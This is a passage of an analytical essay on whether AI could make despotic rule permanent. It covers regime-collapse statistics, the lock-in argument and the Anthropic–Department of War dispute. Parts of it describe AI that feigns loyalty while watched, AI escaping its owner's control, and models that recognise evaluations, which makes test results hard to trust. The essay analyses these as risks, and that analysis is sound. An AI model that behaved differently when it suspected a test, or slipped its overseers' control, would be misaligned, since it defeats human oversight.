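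Whether to remove the operators is now a political question as well as a technical one. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Department of War use its models for fully autonomous weapons, arguing that the models were not reliable enough. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot". A commander shelling enemy trenches may accept a weapon that attacks the wrong target one time in twenty, but the same weapon is riskier for a ruler who sends it into his own capital, where it might hit his supporters or troops.

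The automation of police work lags because so much of the work is physical. AI can read messages and find a wanted face, and *From Democracies to Autocracies* lists predictive policing among the main uses of AI for authoritarian governments. But people still have to climb stairs, search homes and take away anyone who resists. In September 2023 New York's police began testing a patrol robot in the Times Square subway station. It could not use the stairs and needed officers to accompany it. The police withdrew it after a few months. Robots have improved since then, but no country has a force of them that can make arrests.

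Carvalho makes the same distinction between mental and manual work. He notes that AI automates thinking, and that the equivalent for manual work would be general-purpose mobile robots, which the industrial revolution never came close to producing. Until such robots exist in large numbers, a ruler can replace his censors, analysts and many of his clerks with AI, but not most of his policemen.

Even a robot police force would have to be built, charged and repaired. It would depend on mechanics, power station workers, network engineers and chip factories, many of them abroad, much as the tsar's troop trains depended on drivers and signalmen. There would be fewer of these workers than the soldiers the robots replaced, so a ruler could pay and watch them more closely. But they could also do more damage by stopping work, because a faulty software update or a power cut might disable thousands of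 robots at once.

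## How long such a regime could last

Robot police would let a ruler direct more of people's lives, but the regime might not last any longer. The Khmer Rouge, who took power in Cambodia in April 1975, emptied the cities, abolished money and decided what people ate, but a Vietnamese invasion drove them from power after less than four years. Oman's sultans come from a dynasty that has ruled since the 1740s, though for much of that time they had little control over the country's interior. Herzen's warning was mainly about how much a despot could control. How long such a regime could last depends on what ended earlier despotisms and whether AI could prevent it.

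### How despotic regimes have ended

Genghis Khan's own empire broke up over a succession, even though its relay post could carry orders across Asia. His grandson Möngke died on campaign in 1259, and two of his brothers each had himself proclaimed great khan. After their war, the parts of the empire became independent of one another.

Modern despotisms have ended in five main ways, and AI would have to change something different to prevent each.

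| How the regime ended | Example | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler died and his successor changed course | Franco died in 1975, and the king he had chosen let Spain hold free elections in 1977 | Successors could no longer choose a new course |
| A split at the top | Army officers overthrew Portugal's dictatorship in 1974 | The ruler would no longer need officers |
| Revolt | Protests and strikes brought down the Shah of Iran in 1979 | The regime could do without the strikers and without soldiers who might refuse to shoot |
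| Defeat in war | Allied armies destroyed Nazi Germany in 1945 | No foreign state could win |
| Reform from within | Gorbachev loosened the Communist Party's control, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 | Leaders could no longer alter the system |

*New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) records when 280 autocratic regimes began and ended between 1946 and 2010. It defines a regime by the rules that determine which group its leaders come from, so a regime can outlive its leader. Leaders lasted about seven years on average before being ousted, and regimes lasted about twice as long. Only 45% of leadership changes also ended the regime. More than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

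How long an autocracy lasted depended on who ruled it. About 13% of military regimes fell in an average year, compared with 2% of monarchies. In personalist regimes, where one man controls policy and appointments, the regime usually fell with its leader. Such men have good reason to cling to power, because 69% of those who lost it soon faced exile, prison or death, against 37% of those who led dominant-party regimes. A despot who replaced his generals and party officials with AI would be running an extreme personalist regime. He would have removed the people who could overthrow him, along with those who could arrange an orderly succession.

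The causes of collapse have shifted. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, extended the data to 2017. Coups ended about a third of the regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, but only about 9% of those that fell after 2000. The share ended by protests rose from 16% to 23%, matching the share ended by elections.

These figures depend on what counts as the same regime. Geddes and colleagues treat Iran from 1925 to 1979 as one regime. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) dates the end of one Iranian regime to the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the end of another to the coup of 1953. It covers more than 1,900 regimes since 1789, including democracies. The most common endings it found were coups and changes guided by incumbents, and machines that can disperse a crowd are not much help against either.

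A little arithmetic shows how far even the safest of these regimes were from permanence. If a regime's yearly risk of falling, *p*, stays constant, its chance of surviving *n* years is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

At the monarchies' yearly risk of 2%, a regime has an even chance of lasting 34 years and about one chance in 600 million of lasting a thousand. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the yearly risk would have to be below 0.07%, about a thirtieth of the monarchies' rate. Real risks vary, and the Ottoman dynasty ruled for more than six centuries. But anyone who predicts that a regime will last many thousands of years has to show that AI would almost eliminate the old causes of collapse, not just make them somewhat rarer.

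### Whether digital repression prolongs rule

In 2020 Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright argued in *Foreign Affairs* that digital tools were making dictatorships more durable. According to extracts in Democracy Digest, the typical dictatorship ruled for about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and for nearly 25 years since then. This comparison probably overstates the change, because many states were new in the decades after the Second World War and few of their dictatorships could have ruled for long. By 2000, those that survived could have been in power for decades.

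The three researchers test the claim more directly in their working paper. They scored each government by combining experts' ratings of how far it censored, monitored and shut down social media, filtered and shut down the internet, and offered its own platforms. Then they checked whether regimes with higher scores were less likely to fall in the following year. Excluding foreign invasions, the data contain 41 collapses between 2001 and 2017, a yearly risk of about 3.7%. A regime that scored one unit higher, slightly more than a standard deviation, had a risk about 1.3 percentage points lower. Taken literally, that would give a regime an even chance of surviving more than 28 years instead of 18.

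But durable regimes may simply buy more of the technology. A government that has been secure for thirty years has had time to build filters and train censors, and it might have survived without them. So the researchers also tested whether a given regime became safer after it increased its digital repression. The estimated effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. The comparison between regimes also lost its significance under two standard alternative methods. However, there were only 41 collapses, and ratings within one regime change slowly, so the within-regime test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

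The paper's results on protest give another reason to doubt the larger figure. A one-unit increase in digital repression lowered the yearly chance of a protest, which averaged 58%, by about 5 points, or roughly a tenth. Protests and elections together ended fewer than half of the regimes that fell. If digital repression prevented a tenth of those endings, it would lower the yearly risk of collapse by less than 0.2 points, much less than the 1.3 points. The effect could be larger if digital repression stopped the most dangerous protests or exposed plotters inside the government. If it did neither, much of the 1.3 points must come from other differences between the regimes, such as the loyalty of their security forces.

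A rough check is to look at what has happened to the twenty regimes with the highest average digital repression scores in the paper. At least six have fallen, three of them since its data end in 2017. Tunisia's, which ranked third behind North Korea's and Turkmenistan's, fell to protests in 2011, as did Egypt's. An American-led invasion ended Iraq's in 2003. Omar al-Bashir fell in Sudan in 2019 after months of protest, and Sheikh Hasina fled Bangladesh in August 2024, weeks after her government had cut off the internet. Syrian rebels took Damascus that December. Six out of twenty is still a smaller share than in the whole sample, where about 40% of regimes fell between 2000 and 2017. High digital repression is therefore compatible with regimes lasting somewhat longer, but it has not reliably protected them.

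*How Authoritarianism Transforms*, a later review of research on digital dictatorship, concludes that the field still needs more comparative studies and case studies. Beraja and colleagues' work on Chinese facial recognition handled cause and effect better because it used the weather to predict unrest. But they measured unrest in a single regime that survived throughout, so their results cannot show how many years the cameras add to a regime's life. The 2020 ratings also mostly cover blocked websites and internet shutdowns, with little about AI that could replace a ruler's staff.

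### Caplan on succession and outside example

The economist Bryan Caplan considered the most extreme regimes in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), having posted extracts from a draft on Econlib (2005). He found one consolation in their history, which was that the major totalitarian regimes had been fairly brief. Hitler's regime lost a war after twelve years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao Zedong's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives. Caplan asked whether such regimes are inherently short-lived or whether this was a lucky accident.

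Caplan concluded that "succession is the key to longevity". A totalitarian founder needs heirs who believe in the system as firmly as he did. But as long as freer and richer countries exist, the regime must either let its future leaders learn from them, which undermines their faith, or fall behind. Caplan therefore saw two dangers. One was any technology that helps solve the succession problem, such as ways to extend rulers' lives or genetic screening for obedience. The other was movement towards world government, because a regime that ruled everywhere would have no rivals to keep up with and no freer country for its heirs to admire.

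His argument explains why control becomes shallower better than it explains why regimes end. Deng ended the worst of Mao's controls, but the Communist Party stayed in power and has now ruled for longer than the Soviet party did. Reform made its control shallower and may have helped it last. North Korea fits the argument less well. It has passed power from father to son twice without becoming much freer, although Kim Jong Un, by most accounts, went to school in Switzerland. *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (2011), which uses data on 258 non-monarchic rulers since the Second World War, finds that powerful insiders accepted a son as heir where no party had chosen a ruler before. A known heir lets these insiders avoid a leadership struggle.

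Luck also affects how long such a regime lasts. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, a later post on his blog Bet On It, Caplan argued that revolutions bring fanatics to power and that prospects stay bleak until the founding generation dies. He called China "amazingly lucky" to get Deng instead of a second Maoist. So few totalitarian successions are on record that one different heir would noticeably change the pattern.

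Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He repeated the figure on Econlib (2008), admitting that it involved a lot of guesswork. In the chapter he lowered it to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raised it to 25% if only one remains. These estimates can't be derived from data, because nobody has ever observed a world government, but the gap between 0.1% and 25% shows that he thought nearly all of the danger depended on the disappearance of rival countries.

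### The lock-in argument

A ruler could also address the succession problem by handing their aims to AI instead of an heir, an option Caplan did not discuss. Some researchers think this could lead to lock-in, a state of affairs so well protected that it lasts for a very long time whatever others want. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, but he named lock-in as one of the weakest points of his case in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and said no detailed technical report supported it, only some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

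Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman published such a report, *AGI and Lock-in*, in 2022. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to keep an institution pursuing the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, but not that anyone is likely to build such an institution. Their case has three steps.

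First, a regime could store its goals without loss. Paper decays and scribes make mistakes, but computers can keep many copies of a file, compare them and correct any that differ. Suppose a regime keeps 31 copies of a one-gigabyte file. Each bit in each copy has a 1% chance of flipping in a year, and once a year a computer restores every bit to the majority's value. The chance that the file loses even one bit in a million years is about one in fifty million. This assumes that errors in different copies are independent, but a saboteur or a software fault could alter all the copies at once.

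People can still disagree about what a perfectly preserved text means, as Americans do about their constitution of 1787. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore consider storing minds as well, such as AI systems that hold the original values or even digital copies of people, for later officials to consult. This also assumes that the values of the regime's founders contain answers to questions the founders never considered.

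The next step is to have AI carry out the goals. Human officials grow old and their replacements have grown up in a different world, whereas software does not age, and an operator could restart it from a copy saved on its first day. If a system had to learn new things, other copies could check whether its aims had changed. This step depends on solving alignment, so that the AI has the founders' goals and keeps them in situations that nobody tested. An AI that only appeared loyal while its makers were watching would preserve some other goal.

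Finally, the regime must have no rival able to intervene. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. A despot who controls only one country, however completely, does not meet this condition. The condition corresponds to Caplan's world government and is the hardest premise to satisfy by engineering. Even if it were met, the institution would have to survive natural disasters, for instance by spreading its copies over many places.

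If all the premises hold, the five old causes of collapse largely disappear. There is no succession, nobody at the top can change course, the machines do not mutiny, and no foreign army invades. The argument is therefore much stronger as a claim about what perfect technology would permit than as a forecast about any particular ruler.

### What could still end it

The second step is much harder to achieve until the third is complete, because a regime with foreign rivals has to keep replacing its AI with better models, or its police and army will fall behind. Each replacement is a kind of succession, since the new model has to acquire the old one's goals. If each new model has a 99% chance of doing so faithfully, the chance that the original goals survive *k* replacements is 0.99ᵏ, which falls to one half after 69 replacements. With a new model every year, that is about a human lifetime. The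 regime could avoid this drift by keeping its old models, but only if it had no rivals.

Rivals could also attack the machines. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Strong Yet Brittle* argues that authoritarian governments increasingly depend on information technology for growth and administration, and that this dependence will become their "Achilles' Heel". A robot army could be a more serious weakness than a camera network, because a foreign state that broke into it might be able to switch it off rather than just learn a good deal about the regime.

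The people in charge may not want their goals to be permanent. Many despots care more about staying in power than about what happens after they die, and a ruler who has locked in his goals can no longer change them. If he keeps a way to override the machines, whoever gets hold of it after him can change course, as Gorbachev did when he inherited Stalin's state. He could arrange for the override to expire at his death, but then no one could correct a mistake discovered later.

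A group must also be able to trust its own members. Suppose five people share control of an AI army. Any of them who secretly gained sole control of it could take power from the others without persuading a single regiment to join. AI makes coups easier, which helped the five take power but would now threaten each of them. An AI system that all five had inspected might enforce their agreement, but each would have to be sure that none of the others had tampered with it. If they remain mortal, they would also have to agree on who inherits each share.

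The machines might also escape their owner's control. A ruler who had dismissed his soldiers and officials would have nobody to help him if the AI began to pursue its own aims. This would end his regime, but it might not free his subjects, because perfect storage and ageless administrators would preserve an AI system's goals as well as a despot's. Failed alignment is therefore a much weaker objection to lock-in in general than to the permanence of human despotism.

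## Who has the technology and what restrains them

Herzen feared a country in which only the government possessed what science had discovered. An AI despotism would come closest to this if nobody outside the government had comparable systems. Whether this happens depends on who owns the leading systems, how quickly others can get something nearly as good, and what can stop the owners from misusing them.

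### State telegraphs, private railways and AI companies

Many governments kept the telegraph for themselves from the start. Under a French law of 1837, anyone who sent telegraph signals without permission faced up to a year in prison. When France opened its electric lines to the public in 1851, senders had to prove their identity, and officials could refuse messages they thought harmful to public order. Russia's telegraph was also a state service. Private companies ran the wires in Britain until the Post Office took over in 1870, and other private companies continued to run them in the United States.

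Railways were more often private. In 1857, the year of Herzen's letter, Alexander II granted a company with large foreign backing the right to build about 4,000 kilometres of line. The state later bought many lines back, and by the First World War it ran about two thirds of the network. Private ownership did little to restrain the tsars, who could order companies to carry troops. Even in the United States, Congress authorised Abraham Lincoln in January 1862 to take over railways and telegraph lines if public safety required it.

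Private companies own the leading AI systems, as they did most early railways, and sell their services to armies and ministries. Orwell's rule that costly weapons favour despots is hard to apply here, because a leading model is expensive to make but cheap to copy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2024 that models then in training cost about a billion dollars, which few organisations can afford. But once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with enough computers can run it.

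### How much a three-month gap matters

Open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index. In October it estimated a gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity, which would matter more in a coup.

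These comparisons leave out models that companies keep to themselves or share with a few customers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. It had briefed senior American officials first. In June 2026 it released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*). For the two months in between, the selected organisations had a tool that nobody else could buy.

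Whether a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast AI is improving. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every *D* months, a leader who is *g* months ahead can complete tasks that are longer by a factor of

2^(*g*/*D*)

METR estimated in 2025 that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months. At that rate, a model with a three-month lead can complete tasks 1.35 times as long as its rivals can. If the leader also has an unreleased model three months ahead of the public ones, the factor is 1.8. A government's opponents would be at a disadvantage, but they could still write encryption tools and look for flaws in the government's software. If AI began to improve itself and the doubling time fell to two weeks, a three-month lead would mean tasks about 90 times as long. The followers might also speed up and shorten the gap, but only if they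 had similar computers and could work out what the leader had done.

A small average gap can also hide an important ability that only the leader has. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argues that the best closed models keep becoming able to do more valuable tasks, so the open ones are always catching up. If one of those tasks is breaking into an army's command network, the first group that can do it might need its lead to last only one night.

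A state would have an advantage over its opponents even if both used identical models. The largest open-weight models need servers that few households own. A state with data centres could run 100,000 copies while its opponents ran ten. The opponents would also depend on somebody continuing to publish models, and the Chinese government could order Kimi's developer to stop.

### Slow spread, wide access or a democratic lead

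In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people worry too much about the speed of invention, and that AI will take decades to change society, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and reorganised the work, which took nearly forty years. If AI spreads this slowly, people will have time to notice the danger and adapt. The very fast growth in AI's abilities since the paper appeared doesn't refute this argument, which is about how quickly organisations can make use of those abilities.

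Their argument fits a market economy better than a police state. Hospitals adopt new technology slowly partly because patients can sue them, a risk that a despot's police don't face. A despot also doesn't need AI to spread through the whole economy if AI can replace a few thousand censors and guards. The American military has bought AI quickly, launching its GenAI.mil chatbot service only three years after ChatGPT appeared. But giving soldiers a chatbot is much easier than reorganising an army so that it no longer needs them, and Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right that such a reorganisation will take decades.

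Others regard wide access as the main safeguard. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing powerful models would reserve them for governments and large companies, which could then dominate everybody else. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that if everyone has similar models, large institutions with more computing power can restrain smaller bad actors. But a government is one of those large institutions and would have the same advantage over its citizens, so this argument may reassure people who fear terrorists but not those who fear the government.

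Wide access also helps despots, because a small autocracy that could never build a leading model can download one, train away its refusals and use it without any supplier's permission. The access might not last, either, since Zuckerberg wrote in 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. The best argument for open models is that no government can recall one after thousands of people have downloaded it. Open models would at least prevent a complete government monopoly, which was Herzen's condition, even if they left the government far stronger than its subjects.

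In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argued that democracies must lead in AI because autocracies will use it to rule. He too expects AI to free autocrats from depending on people who might refuse an order. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then about democracies with advanced AI, then about other undemocratic countries with large data centres. AI companies come next, which he found awkward to say as the head of one. He wants democracies to stop selling chips and chip-making tools to China, and to arm themselves with AI.

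Amodei considers the reply that people could defend themselves with AI of their own. He answers that they would need systems about as powerful as the attacker's, and that whoever is ahead might become impossible to catch if their AI designs its own successors. Even if several states were evenly matched, each could still repress its own population, which is a serious problem for supporters of wide access.

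Critics doubt Amodei's motives. The Decoder reports that some accuse Anthropic of spreading fear to limit competition, while others point to its military contract. A more basic problem is that a democracy's AI passes to whoever governs next. Amodei accepts this, and compares armed democracies to an immune system that can attack the body. He wants democracies to use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic enemies. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright, and he wants great caution with autonomous weapons because he fears that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

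### Anthropic and the Department of War

Within weeks Amodei was in open conflict with his government over where to draw that line. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of War awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department had not treated these limits as a security risk and had given the company top-secret clearance after eighteen months of vetting.

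In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei until 5 pm on the 27th to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created to protect military systems from sabotage by adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits.

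In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused and gave a different reason for each limit. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to control them. He wrote that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that the law had not kept up with it. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anybody's life. "All lawful uses" would therefore include uses that Congress had never considered.

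On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation, forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, and accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. His under secretary, Emil Michael, had written the memorandum calling Anthropic a hostile party. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said the two sides were "very close".

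The government still had a serious argument. Officers plan operations around their equipment, and they cannot have a supplier deciding partway through which uses it approves. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the supplier of a critical system creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. Anthropic answered that operational decisions belonged to the military and that its two exceptions concerned broad kinds of use.

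Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had designated it under two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures in March (*Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*) and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that it had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had not given the company a chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, or alter or shut down a model it had delivered. The limits on Claude's use therefore existed only in the contract. By the August ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

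The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer had argued that the government could choose not to buy a model that did not meet its needs. Katsas's worry is compatible with Lin's findings, because even though Anthropic cannot switch off a delivered model, a model that has learned to refuse certain tasks could still stop by itself.

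On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November.

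### What the courts could and could not do

Lin's court made the government produce its reasons, a four-page memorandum, and struck down the broadest penalties. But a government can act much faster than a court, and agencies began removing Claude on the day of Trump's post. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the department obtains vital AI during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic puts its lost business in the billions of dollars.

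After Lin's ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The second designation was still in force, so he was not necessarily defying her. A government that can punish a company under two laws can keep much of the penalty even after losing in one court.

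Neither court had to decide whether the department may use AI to watch Americans. A company with expensive lawyers could challenge its punishment, but people under secret surveillance usually don't know about it. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that the government would intercept their calls. A new law could help by prohibiting AI surveillance of Americans. Amodei supports such a law and suggests a constitutional amendment might be necessary, because the government could probably record every conversation on a public street without violating the current Constitution.

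### Whether a company's refusal is a check on power

In some ways Anthropic acted like the German central bank in 1920, which would not pay Kapp without an authorised signature. But Kapp had seized power illegally, while Hegseth served an elected president. A company that could prevent an elected government from doing what the law allows would have taken over part of the government's power, and Americans cannot vote out Anthropic's board as they can a president.

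Anthropic had little power over the department. It could withhold its product, as a soldier can withhold his labour, but it could not stop other companies from supplying theirs. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors and that they had never raised such concerns. The refusal would have been much closer to a veto if Anthropic had kept a hidden switch in its models, or if its technology had been years ahead of its competitors'.

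A company's refusal is therefore most effective as a safeguard when the company has no close rivals, which is also when the company itself is most dangerous. If a willing competitor is three months behind, a refusal delays a determined government by about three months. The leading companies could achieve more by refusing together, but then a few chief executives would be setting military policy. Anthropic's limit on surveillance also covered only Americans.

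The refusal did more to inform the public than to stop the government. Without it, few people would have known that the department wanted to remove these limits, and Congress would have had less reason to consider replacing them with a law. On balance the refusal was a check, though a weak one, because Anthropic acted openly and left the decision with the government. The company would be a threat if it secretly enforced its views through models that a government could no longer do without.

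### Divided control and insiders who object

Amodei suggests that branches of government other than the executive might help oversee powerful military AI. Armies already divide control over some weapons. For example, two American officers must act together to launch a land-based nuclear missile. Suppose five people, including a judge and an opposition leader, hold keys to a drone army, and each has an independent 30% chance of approving an unlawful order. The order has about a 16% chance of going through if it needs three keys, and about a 0.2% chance if it needs all five.

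The stricter rule would also obstruct the country's defence. If each keyholder independently fails to approve a lawful order one time in twenty, requiring all five keyholders to approve blocks 23% of lawful orders, while requiring any three of the five blocks about 0.1%. A government that fears sudden failures in wartime will therefore prefer the looser rule. Neither rule offers much protection if the ruler appoints all the keyholders, or if somebody can copy the software onto drones without locks.

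Staff inside a company or ministry can also object, or expose a plan that depends on secrecy. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a protest against Project Maven, in which the company's AI helped the Pentagon to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons. The protest kept Google out for several years, but other companies continued the work. Google dropped the pledge in February 2025, and that December the Pentagon began offering its staff Google's Gemini. In March 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, their employers' competitor.

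Employers can punish staff financially for speaking out. Until 2024, OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements under which they risked losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. It stopped after journalists revealed the practice. Since January 2026, a California law has protected some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. People who reveal a classified programme can still go to prison.

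### Testing models that know about tests

Outside evaluators can look for dangers that a company's staff have missed or hidden, but only if somebody gives them access. Their work may also protect the buyer more than the public. The Department of War and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for use. These tests protect the department from a disloyal supplier, but no outside evaluator does comparable testing to protect the public from the department.

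Refusals built into a model still apply where its maker cannot see how it is used. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude not to help anyone seize power illegitimately. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its published rules for how its models should behave, rules out using them for persecution, mass surveillance or undermining participation in civic life. But Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general models, and says that specialised ones may not fully fit it. Customers often have good reasons to want fewer refusals, though a secret police force would ask for the same change. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic helped to remove the obstacle.

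It is also hard to find out whether a model would refuse to help with a real coup. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Such a model may still behave in tests as it would elsewhere, but testers cannot easily tell.

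Suppose a model refuses to help with a coup in all 1,000 test scenarios. If every result counts, the testers can be 95% confident that it would comply less than about 0.3% of the time. If they count only the 4% of scenarios in which it did not suspect a test, they have 40 results and can rule out only compliance rates above about 7%. At that rate, a plotter who asked ten separate copies would have roughly an even chance of finding one that agreed.
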